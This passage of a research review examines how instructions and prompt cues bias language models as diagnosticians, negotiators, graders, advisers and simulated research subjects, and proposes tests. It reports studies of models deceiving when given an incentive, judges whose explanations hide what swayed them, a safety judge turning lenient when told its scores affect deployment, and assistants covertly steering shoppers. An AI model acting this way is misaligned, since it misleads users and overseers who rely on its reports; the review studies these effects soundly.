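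Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with one third, the share of errors that would match the patient's belief if models chose wrong answers at random. That baseline is too low, because the belief they gave the patient was the most plausible wrong option, which models would choose more often than the other wrong options anyway. A better baseline would be the share of errors that fell on the same option with an ordinary patient. The comparison with one third is still convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but less so for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

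The drops also make the doctor models look more irrational than they were. The models never saw the original case description and had to rely on what the patient told them. If a patient dwells on the symptoms of one disease, even a careful doctor may think that disease more likely. The simulated patients were also unusually stubborn, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that many real patients show subtler biases.

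They tried three prompts to protect the doctor models:

- A warning to look for the patient's bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points.
- An instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, by 2.5 to 5.5 points.
- An instruction to separate facts from opinions step by step changed accuracy by between −7.0 and +2.5 points.

Making the models' answers less random did not help either. With biased patients, lowering the temperature to zero reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by 13.3 points. This may be because the conversation had already made the patient's diagnosis the most likely answer, so removing randomness made the model choose it more often.

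In the last remedy, the original model still talked to the patient, but o1-mini, a reasoning model, made the final diagnosis from the transcript. This raised accuracy with biased patients by 10 to 39 points in five of the six setups. Zuo and colleagues report that it recovered about 90% to 140% of the accuracy lost to bias there. But o1-mini is also better at diagnosis, so accuracy rose with ordinary patients too. To isolate the effect on bias, the last column of the table compares ordinary and biased patients when o1-mini diagnosed both. By this measure, the accuracy lost to bias fell by 43% to 62% in four setups, fell slightly with Gemini 1.5 Pro and increased with GPT-4o.

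When o1-mini conducted the whole consultation, a biased patient lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. Its accuracy fell more when it read another model's conversation, perhaps because the first model had asked poor follow-up questions or agreed with the patient. A second model can therefore help, but it can't fully make up for a flawed conversation.

### Sellers who exploit anchoring

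In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested instructions to exploit a bias in someone else. Two copies of a model negotiated the prices of 161 items from real online listings. The researchers told some sellers to use the anchoring effect and to "make an initial offer higher than the target price". They also warned some of the buyers about this tactic.

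The researchers gave each side a target price. The table shows where the average final price fell between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's (100%), converted from the study's utility scores:

| Model | No order | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

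In one negotiation, a GPT-4o seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. With the order to be biased, the seller opened at $2,750 rather than $2,550, and they settled on $2,450 rather than $2,150.

The sellers clearly followed the order and got better prices, but this is only weak evidence that the buyers were biased. A higher opening offer leaves more room for concessions, and a buyer may reasonably take it as a sign that the seller won't go very low. The prompt also allowed buyers to pay more for a very good item or other perks. In the apartment example, the seller who anchored also offered to discuss including utilities, which could justify part of the higher price.

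The warning helped in all four models but did not cancel the effect. It came with advice to focus on the target price, make a low counteroffer and ask the seller to justify the price. The improvement may therefore come as much from better bargaining as from knowing about anchoring.

Takenami and colleagues also tested reasoning models as buyers. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 lost about as much to the seller's tactic as GPT-4o did. With a warning, o1 lost significantly less, and QwQ-32B did no worse on average than it did against an ordinary seller. Longer reasoning may have done little for these buyers without the warning's advice, although QwQ-32B did better than Qwen2.5-32B even without it.

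### How these routes compare with a direct order

No experiment has compared all these routes on the same model and task. The closest comparison is for loss aversion, where more explicit prompts went with stronger bias. In the coin-toss study, GPT-4o had a λ of about 1.2 after reading about loss-averse people, and 1.79 when it was given the abstract and told to use nothing else. In Yee and Koh's experiment, which included GPT-4o, a profile telling models to act as a loss-averse investor produced a λ of 3.00. However, the two studies used different bets, and a model that accepted even the smallest loss in the coin tosses could not score above 2.5.

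For other tasks, an order can have less effect than a suggestion, as it did in medical tests of GPT-4. A patient's mistaken belief is harder to reject outright than an order, because the same message contains symptoms the model needs for its diagnosis.

Descriptions may also give better control over the strength of a bias. When Pilli and Nallur ordered GPT-4.1 to be biased, it showed a stronger status quo bias than people do, whereas Qwen closely matched the typical choices described to it in both versions of the coin-toss experiment. A report of how a particular group chooses may simulate that group better than an order to be biased. But the model would then mostly repeat the data in its prompt, which limits what researchers could learn from its answers.

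## What does obedience to a bias instruction reveal about spontaneous bias?

A model that obeys an instruction to be biased can evidently turn the name or description of a bias into biased answers. This is only weak evidence about why it shows the same bias unasked, but a stronger conclusion is tempting:

1. A model that can act out a bias on request has learned what that bias looks like.
2. The same knowledge drives its answers when nobody asks for the bias.
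3. Spontaneous bias is therefore unrequested imitation of people.

The argument is attractive because human text in the training data would explain both kinds of bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih defend a similar view, that models mimic the human behaviour documented in their training data. But their experiments show only that models copy behaviour described in the prompt, not that training text has the same effect when the prompt mentions no human behaviour.

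### Does acting out a bias require knowing it?

What obedience reveals about spontaneous bias depends on how much the prompt explains. The numerical prompt by Liu and colleagues defines full authority bias as always trusting authority figures, so a model could follow it even if the term never appeared in its training data. Pilli and Nallur only named status quo bias, so GPT-4.1 had to supply the meaning itself, although the name strongly suggests it.

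Some biases are also easier to act out than others. A model can show status quo bias in a single prompt by keeping whatever it already has. Framing bias appears only as a difference between the answers to two prompts, and the model gets one prompt at a time. To act it out, the model has to use the fact that people tend to take the sure option when the wording stresses gains and to gamble when it stresses losses. This may be one reason the instruction strengthened GPT-4.1's status quo bias in two of three problems but weakened its framing bias in two of three.

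At least one model seems to have learned the framing pattern. When Bose told gpt-oss-120B that a task was a framing experiment, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time in the gain version and 37.5% in the loss version. The first premise is therefore plausible for models that respond correctly when given only the name of a bias.

A model that does not show a bias when instructed to may still have learned about it. Naming the sunk cost effect never made gpt-oss-120B show it, though the model's training text almost certainly discussed sunk costs. The task stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which may have left the model little reason to continue.

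### Is the same knowledge at work when nobody asks?

The same behaviour can have different causes. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe an experiment in which people learned to fear a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some only heard that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted alike when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be consciously seen, the group that had only heard about the shock stopped reacting.

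When Pilli and Nallur instructed GPT-4.1 to be biased, its risky-choice framing effect weakened, and it showed a strong status quo bias in the investment problem, where it had shown almost none before. If the same knowledge drove both instructed and spontaneous bias, we might instead expect the instruction to strengthen whatever bias the model already had.

In the investment problem, GPT-4.1 could act out status quo bias but did so only when the prompt asked for it, so being able to act out a bias is not enough to produce it spontaneously. That ability could still explain spontaneous bias in other problems. The drop in the framing effect is harder to interpret because the instruction combined several requests.

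Refusals also make instructed bias differ from spontaneous bias. In the medical tests, GPT-4 mostly resisted instructions to be biased, but misleading sentences still swayed it. Both kinds of bias could still have the same source, since the model can refuse the instruction before it uses what it knows.

Failure to comply therefore does not prove that a model is unbiased. In another of Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between its own group and another, where the groups differed only in their taste in paintings. When the prompt named the experiment, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona and 2.5% with an agreeable one. When it answered, it favoured its own group by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the points in both conditions. It is unknown how the model would have divided the points in the cases it refused. It was also refusing the task itself, since no one had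 told it to be unfair.

### What steering can show

The best evidence that instructed and spontaneous bias share a cause comes from steering. Liu and colleagues extracted a direction from their "Pretend" prompts, and steering the model along it also shifted its answers to questions without such a prompt. Something the instruction changes inside the model can therefore also change its uninstructed answers.

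This demonstrates a usable route to biased answers, but not that spontaneous bias normally takes it. A simplified linear model makes the difference clear. Let $d$ be the change in activations when we add the trigger to an uninstructed prompt, and let $w$ measure how strongly each change in activations favours the biased answer. The trigger's total effect on the answer is $w \cdot d$. If the steering direction $v$ has length 1, we can split that effect into two parts:

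$$w \cdot d = \underbrace{(d \cdot v)(w \cdot v)}_{\text{along the steering direction}} + \underbrace{w \cdot d_{\perp}}_{\text{along other directions}}$$

Here $d_{\perp}$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $v$. Steering with strength $\lambda$ adds $\lambda v$ to the activations and changes the answer by $\lambda(w \cdot v)$. If steering works, $w \cdot v$ isn't zero. But the experiment doesn't measure $d \cdot v$, which is how far the trigger itself moves the activations along $v$. If $d \cdot v$ is zero, the spontaneous bias doesn't depend on $v$, however well steering works.

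The steering direction also comes from instructions. Schulz and Scheuber note that a direction computed from texts about a state still gets its content from description, even though it enters the model through the activations. Steering may therefore act like an instruction given without words. Liu and colleagues warn that tuned models often refuse explicit bias instructions, so a carelessly extracted direction could represent refusal instead of the bias. When Huang and colleagues steered against bias, random directions worked almost as well as the extracted ones, so a change in the answers doesn't necessarily mean that the direction represents the bias.

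### Comparing instructed and spontaneous behaviour inside a model

The closest direct comparison concerns deception instead of cognitive bias. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scenarios that contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest or deceptive, and others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Luikham then calculated how the model's activations differed between honest and deceptive cases, separately for instructed and spontaneous deception.

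The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were partly similar while the model was answering, but almost unrelated at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. During the answer, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. At the last token of the prompt, it was only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

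Yet the directions from that last token worked best for steering. On prompts without an order to deceive, the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, and the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. Two almost unrelated directions could produce the same behaviour, so successful steering with a direction can't show that it is the usual cause. The published cosines, however, come from a slightly later layer than the ones Luikham steered.

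Detection results also suggest that instructed and spontaneous deception differ. In sorting answers into fabrication, omission and honesty, classifiers trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with about 93% for classifiers trained on spontaneous deception. These results come from one model and from scenarios written by another, so they may not hold for anchoring or framing.

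Role-play can also change what a model says without much change in how it represents truth internally. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who accepted some ideas that science has since rejected. Prompted models took on the characters convincingly, but their internal representation of truth changed little, as measured with probes that distinguish true from false statements by the model's activations.

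Even training Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers moved the outdated claims by only 0.05 on a probe scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave broadly, moved falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. A model instructed to be biased may likewise give biased answers without the internal changes that accompany its spontaneous bias. The parallel is loose, however, because the probes measure something like belief, and a person can be biased without holding any particular false belief.

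Researchers have so far mapped the connections behind anchoring only when it arises spontaneously, not when a model is instructed to show it. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) asked four models 100 factual questions, each after a sentence about a slot machine that showed an irrelevant number or, in the control, a string of Xs. They ranked the connections between each model's components by how much they contributed to the anchor's effect. Pretrained and tuned versions of the same model shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, which fits the evidence from Itzhak and colleagues that pretraining matters more to bias than instruction data does.

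These pathways are in different layers in different models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) traced anchoring to early layers. Owusu and colleagues also found it concentrated fairly early in Llama, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Nobody appears to have checked whether models use the same pathways when they are instructed to anchor.

### Would a shared cause mean imitation of people?

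Bose's anchoring results show why the model might not be imitating people, even if the same knowledge produced both instructed and spontaneous bias. gpt-oss-120B ignored the anchor completely when the questions were about real facts. When they were about invented quantities, its anchoring index was between 0.90 and 1.01, where 1 means the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. The human benchmark is about 0.49, even when people know something about the subject.

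A good imitation of people would fall somewhere in the middle. The model instead used the relevant information it had and otherwise repeated the only number available, which may be a reasonable way to answer a question about something that doesn't exist. Questions on which the model has partial information would be a better test.

### Four other explanations

Some results that look like imitation could have simpler causes. Each predicts a different pattern:

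| Explanation | Without a bias instruction | With a bias instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Bias appears in new scenarios as well as famous ones | The same biases usually grow, using the same internal pathways |
| Recognising a famous experiment | Bias fades when the scenario is new | The order works best on famous tasks, and naming the experiment may be enough |
| Guessing what the questioner wants | Bias depends on hints about the purpose | Answers follow the bias named, even if the task tests another one |
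| Preferring an option's position | The apparent bias changes when the options move | The order may strengthen the habit, but the result still depends on position |
| Ceiling effect | A strong existing preference can hide a bias, or the bias is already at its maximum | The order has no visible effect or can only lower the score |

Models may well recognize the classic experiments, because training text describes them and their results. In Bose's conformity test, Llama 3.3 70B with an agreeable persona followed the group in 46.2% of cases when the prompt named Asch's experiment and used the original line-judging task, but in only 3.8% with new symbols instead of lines. We would expect this difference if the model was recalling the experiment, although the new task was also harder for some models.

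Framing gave the opposite result. With no persona, naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's framing effect from about 0.02 to 0.619 on the textbook disease problem, and to 0.787 on a new scenario. Because the effect also appeared on the new scenario, the model can't simply have repeated a remembered result for the disease problem. It may still have known that framing experiments usually find a difference between gains and losses. Each figure comes from a single scenario, so the larger effect on the new one may not generalise.

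Models also sometimes mention psychology without being told they are in an experiment. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tested models for human illusions about time, found references to psychological research in 386 of 1,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. But about half of the matching phrases were "cognitive load theory", which suggests familiarity with the field more than recognition of a particular experiment.

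Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to measure how much of a result could come from familiar text. Before running an experiment, researchers ask models from other developers to predict how a person would respond to the same prompt. They tried this on a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after stories of trauma and fell after relaxation exercises. All three outside models predicted both changes, so the experiment can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a likely continuation of the text. None of the 43 studies they audited had ruled out the second explanation.

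A model does not need to remember the experiment to guess what the questioner wants. The psychologist Martin Orne called the cues that reveal an experimenter's expectations "demand characteristics", and human participants respond to them too. An instruction to be biased is an extreme case because it states the expectation openly. Bose suggests testing a model by mislabelling the task, such as describing a conformity task as a study of anchoring. The model should still conform if it recognises the task, but not if it follows the label. Bose has not yet run this test.

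The answer format can also cause false results. In surveys, the models that Huang and colleagues tested strongly preferred the first option. If a test always lists the status quo first, an instruction to answer intuitively could strengthen that preference, which would then look like status quo bias.

The number of options matters too. With nine options, Owusu and colleagues found that low anchors lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's estimates and high anchors raised them on 66% of questions. With two options, this happened on only 2% of questions, and high anchors lowered the model's estimates on average. Many classic bias tests offer only two options.

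A bias can go undetected when a model makes the same choice almost every time. In the unlabelled framing test, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings. The loss wording may have made gambling more attractive, but not enough to change the choice. The college problem had the opposite limit, because GPT-4.1's bias was already at its maximum and could not measure any higher.

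### A test that could decide

A stronger experiment would give the pretrained and tuned versions of one model the same tasks under four conditions: no instruction, a neutral instruction, an order to be biased and an order to avoid bias. Each condition needs a control and a treatment, in both a textbook scenario and a new one, which makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The order of the options should vary, and there should be enough of them to avoid the reversals that Owusu and colleagues found.

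Their measure of anchoring would also reduce the ceiling problem. It compares the scores that the model gives to two answers before converting them to probabilities:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor answer})$$

If adding an anchor lowers $m$, the anchor answer has become more competitive, even if the model still chooses the correct one.

The pretrained model may need unrelated worked examples to learn the format. If it still ignores the instruction to show the bias, the comparison shows that tuning taught the model to obey, but leaves open whether tuning also taught it the bias. Schulz and Scheuber suggest also comparing the tuned model with a "told copy", which reads the training examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. If reading a sample of the tuning data produces the same bias as training on it, the result can't show that training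 did anything more than reading does. The earlier experiment in which eight ordinary chat turns made a pretrained Llama follow misleading cues was close to this comparison.

An instruction to avoid a bias needs its own control. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models represented a concept more strongly than usual even when told not to think about it. Telling a model to avoid anchoring could therefore activate the idea of anchoring. Telling it to avoid an unrelated bias instead would help separate the effect of mentioning anchoring from the general effect of a warning.

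The decisive part is a comparison inside the model:

1. Use the uninstructed runs to find the connections through which the trigger changes the answer.
2. Compare the biased order with the neutral instruction to find the connections through which the order changes it.
3. In an uninstructed treatment run, reset the connections used by the order to their values in the control, and measure how much of the spontaneous bias remains.
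4. Repeat the third step with random connections, and with those used by an unrelated order.

If the same knowledge produces both kinds of bias, the third step should remove most of the spontaneous bias in both versions of the model, including in new scenarios. The resets in the fourth step should remove much less. If most of the spontaneous bias remains after the third step, the bias instruction probably works mainly through a different mechanism.

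Researchers would have to find the connections separately in each version of the model. In one of Owusu and colleagues' tests, the top 5% of connections from pretrained Qwen recovered 92% of the difference between its control and anchored answers. The top 5% from the tuned version recovered only 29% in the pretrained model. Researchers should also train any probes on whether uninstructed answers were biased, instead of on the wording of the prompts. Huang and colleagues' improved probes were 97.8% accurate on average, but each prompt still contained advice for or against a mental shortcut, so the probes may have detected the advice.

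A positive result would support a shared cause, but would not show whether the model learned the bias from people's behaviour or from psychologists' descriptions of it. To find out, researchers could pretrain two small models, one with the literature on cognitive biases and one without it, and compare their answers to the tasks without a bias instruction.

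## How far can model judgements be trusted in decisions and evaluations?

Model judgements can be very accurate when a task has a checkable answer. But one sentence in the prompt can change them substantially, and the model's explanation often doesn't mention that sentence. The harm depends on how the model is used. A biased grader changes scores or picks the wrong winner. A biased adviser influences someone who can't see the prompt, and a model simulating a research subject can produce the result that its prompt told it to produce.

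### Models that grade answers

Teachers and AI developers use models as judges to score answers or pick the better of two. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues tested the effect of prompting such judges to be severe. The models graded 570 students' submissions for a computer vision exam worth 35 points. Two human graders had also marked every submission, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average.

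The neutral prompt described the model as a "strict but fair teaching assistant". The severe prompt described it as harsh, told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and banned partial credit for any task that did not run correctly. With the neutral prompt, the 17 open models differed from the human average by between 2.85 and 7.49 points. With the severe prompt, 14 of them differed from it by at least 8 points, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave an average score of 0.00.

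The human average was about 26 points, so a zero for everyone is not just a harsher version of the same judgement. Many students must have submitted work that ran, and the instruction didn't tell the models to withhold credit from them. The leading commercial models changed much less. The table gives their average error in points, including results from a second exam, on machine learning, worth about 65 points:

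| Grader | Vision exam, neutral | Vision exam, severe | Second exam, neutral | Second exam, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |
| One human against the other | 2.61 | | 5.13 | |

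The scoring errors came from the rules about credit, not the harsh tone. When the researchers replaced "HARSH" with "FAIR" but kept the rules, Mistral Small's scores were still off by about 25 points. The rules also banned partial credit, which the rubric required.

On the second exam, the severe prompt made ten of the 17 open models worse and seven better. Most of the models had been too generous with the neutral prompt, so the instruction to be harsh offset an existing error. None of the 17 improved on the vision exam. A lower error after a bias instruction is therefore poor evidence that the instruction makes a model a better judge.

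A judge's severity can affect its verdicts less when it only has to compare an answer with the correct one. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small open models six roles, including a strict and a lenient judge, and the accuracy of the best models varied by at most 0.55% across roles. But a judge's accuracy can stay the same even if it starts wrongly passing answers instead of wrongly failing them.

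Ordinary prompts can cause this kind of change too. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on marking 600 answers to very difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. Accuracy averaged 96.5%. More detailed prompts cut the share of errors that were too lenient by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. But errors were rare. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600 answers, so a change of 28.9 points amounts to roughly six verdicts.

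The accuracy figure is also somewhat inflated. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the judge designs gave it, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

### Cues that nobody meant as instructions

Information in a judge's prompt can also bias the verdict, even when the prompt doesn't ask for leniency or severity. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence in the prompt about the consequences for the model that wrote them. With a neutral prompt, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses in one dataset. When the prompt said that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users, it flagged 23.3%, although one would expect a careful judge to become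 stricter.

That was the largest shift. The share of unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of the 72 comparisons. The researchers report this as highly significant, but their test counts "no change" as leniency and treats comparisons that share a baseline as independent. The overall shift toward leniency is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than their p-value suggests.

An earlier score can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The treatment prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below 4. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the texts 0.71 points lower on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points,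 while Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

The judges could not know that the earlier score was random, and a real score would have been some evidence of quality. It is also unclear how much of the effect is anchoring. In one GPT-4.1 task, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. In another, higher earlier scores did raise the new one, as anchoring predicts. Either way, a second verdict is not an independent check if the judge can see the first. In a test on real messages with human labels, adding a wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%.

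### When bias changes the ranking

A judge that is equally harsh on everyone lowers the scores but keeps the order. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that 12 models grading the same Brazilian exam essays differed in severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Yet all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. Such severity matters most where there is a pass mark. A change in severity can also be mistaken for a change in the students, since one model upgrade alone shifted scores by 133 points.

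Rankings become less reliable when a judge treats some answers differently from others. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas, changing the judge often reordered the models. The judges' rankings also agreed only weakly or moderately with those of human panels.

The newest judges have overcome one well-known cause of such errors. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked models to pick the better of two answers, and told them to ignore the answers' order, their length and the names of the assistants. Because a judge may change its mind when it gets the same prompt twice, the researchers subtracted those changes:

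$$\text{excess} = \text{share of verdicts changed by the cue} - \text{share changed by repetition}$$

When the two answers swapped places, the excess was at most 6 percentage points for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024. All seven received the same instruction, so the improvement comes from the models, not the wording.

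Emotional tone and fake citations swayed the newer judges as much as the older ones. On questions with definite answers, the five newer judges picked the better answer 94% to 98% of the time. That fell to 77% to 84% after one of the answers was rewritten to add padding or emotion. Some of the changed verdicts may be correct, because the two answers differed mainly in clarity, and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

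Adding more judges doesn't solve this if they share the bias. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combined the votes of 17 models on pairs of chatbot answers with known human preferences. The majority picked the wrong answer in 34% of cases. People's tastes differ, so no judge could get all of these right, but the result shows that a majority of models is a poor substitute for a human check. Ba and colleagues propose also measuring how much the verdicts change when the answers are reordered or the rubric becomes stricter.

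### Models that advise people

The operator of a chatbot can bias its advice through the system prompt, and the user normally sees only the answer. For example, a shop could tell its assistant to favour certain brands. Many users know that such prompts exist, but that doesn't tell them what a particular prompt contains. In a survey of 109 people for *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), only 11.9% were fully unaware of system prompts.

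The same information can also have a stronger effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) compared the two placements for demographic details. In every model tested, putting the details in the system prompt produced more bias in descriptions of demographic groups. It could also cause larger changes in how the model ranked people for resources.

Users rarely notice when an assistant steers them. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an assistant nudged people towards sponsored products. Only 22.3% of participants in one persuasion condition and 14.6% in another reported any bias. Labelling the sponsored products helped only a little.

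Explaining the assistant's motive to users may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an assistant with a hidden objective on 488 people. Those who saw disclosures of its incentives and tactics during the conversation moved 78% less towards that objective than those who saw none. A real operator with something to hide would have little reason to disclose this.

### Do explanations reveal the influence?

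A user might hope to find the bias by asking the model for its reasons. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six judges, which chose between two answers and explained each choice. The researchers labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels:

| Judge and task | Shift towards the "2025" answer | Explanations that mention the date |
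|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| GPT-4o, creative writing | 16 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, creative writing | 71 points | 0% |

A recent date can be a sensible reason to trust a factual answer, but it is weak evidence of a story's quality. Accurate explanations would not need to mention the date every time, because the label changed only some of the judge's choices. If the date decided about 30% of GPT-4o's choices between factual answers, we might expect about 30% of its explanations to mention it, but none did. Mentioning the date did not remove the bias either, since Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it and still favoured the newer answer.

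Visible reasoning was no more informative in the experiment on consequences. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgements for references to retraining, shutdown, deployment or similar stakes, and found none. A keyword search can miss unusually worded references, but it is unlikely to miss all of them.

A judge's explanation can even contradict its verdict. In the vision exam, the researchers read two of the severe graders' explanations for scores of zero and found that 20% of one grader's and 43% of the other's listed partial credit that the score left out. Changing the prompt and checking whether the answer changes is therefore a better test of influence than reading the explanation. Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may disclose more.

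### Bias passed on through summaries

An assistant can influence a decision without giving advice or being instructed to be biased. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested five families of models on summarising and fact-checking. On average, the models changed the sentiment of the source text in 26.42% of cases, for example by making a mixed review sound positive, and gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in 10.12% of cases.

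The researchers also found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the original. This is direct evidence that summaries can change decisions, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the shift in sentiment, since a summary is also shorter and leaves out detail. A comparison with summaries of the same length that kept the original sentiment would isolate the effect of that shift.

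### Models that stand in for human subjects

If a researcher tells a model to show status quo bias and it does, the researcher has learned that the model follows instructions. The result is evidence about people only if the model would have answered differently had people not had the bias. We can express this as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{model shows the bias} \mid \text{people have it})}{P(\text{model shows the bias} \mid \text{people do not})}$$

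In Pilli and Nallur's status quo experiment, GPT-4.1 showed the bias in all six cases when instructed to, but people showed it in only four. The model therefore showed the bias in 4/4 of the cases where people did and in 2/2 of the cases where they didn't. The ratio of these two rates is 1, which means that we can't learn anything about people from the model's answer. Two cases without a human bias are very few, but the problem would remain with more, because the model is instructed to show the bias whether or not people do.

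Pilli and Nallur chose their problems partly because each had shown a consistent status quo bias in the original experiments and again in a 2021 replication. In the investment problem, their own participants showed no clear bias, so the instructed model's choices matched the published results but not those of the people it was supposed to simulate. A researcher without new human data would have taken the match with published results as confirmation that the simulation was accurate.

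A simulation can be unfaithful even when the model isn't instructed to show a bias. With the same minimal prompt, GPT-5 missed all the human status quo biases that GPT-4.1 reproduced, and only the human data could show which model was closer to people. Developers train these models to be helpful assistants, not typical people, so there is no reason to expect typical human errors by default. Pilli and Nallur also cite research in which models overestimated how rational people are.

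Researchers can use a simulation in which models are told to show a bias to answer a what-if question, such as how a market might behave if most traders copied each other. To support a claim about real people, researchers need to compare the model with people on tasks they did not use to choose the prompt. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the prompt until the model reproduced results they already had.

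### A testing procedure

The same basic test works for all three uses:

1. Write matched control and treatment tasks that differ only in the trigger. If the trigger can sit on either of two answers, test both positions.
2. Use several wordings of each task and each instruction.
3. Run every task with no added instruction, a neutral instruction of similar length, an instruction to show the bias and an instruction to show the opposite bias.
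4. Repeat each prompt several times, including the neutral ones.
5. Report changed output, changed bias and refusals separately.

Testing a trigger on only the worse answer can make a bias look like good judgement. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of text. These models tended to choose against answers with the study's fake citations. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

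Several wordings are needed because a result may depend on a particular wording. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

The test should also include the system prompt that real users will get. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how a model's own values bias its answers. Adding the public system prompt of Anthropic's chatbot more than halved this bias in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a test without the prompt would have overstated the bias in the product.

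Repeated runs show how much of a change is noise. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges score each response ten times. The scores varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, where even a small inconsistency can change which response wins. Repetition can't correct a bias, though. Sunkavalli found that averaging several runs made scores more stable but not more accurate.

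Refusals should be counted separately because they can otherwise be mistaken for resistance to bias. Knipper and colleagues sorted answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated, and defined resistance as the share of all answers that were not biased. A model that never answered the question would therefore get a perfect score.

An invented example shows why the average score is not enough. A judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems on a ten-point scale. System A writes cautiously and System B writes confidently.

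| Instruction to the judge (invented figures) | System A | System B | Average | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.4 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Be lenient | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Prefer confident answers | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.1 | −0.4 |
| Prefer cautious answers | 7.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 1.6 |

The instruction to be lenient raises the average by 0.9 points but doesn't change A's lead. The instruction to prefer confident answers leaves the average at 7.1 but puts B in first place. Anyone who monitored only the average would notice the effect of leniency but miss the change in ranking.

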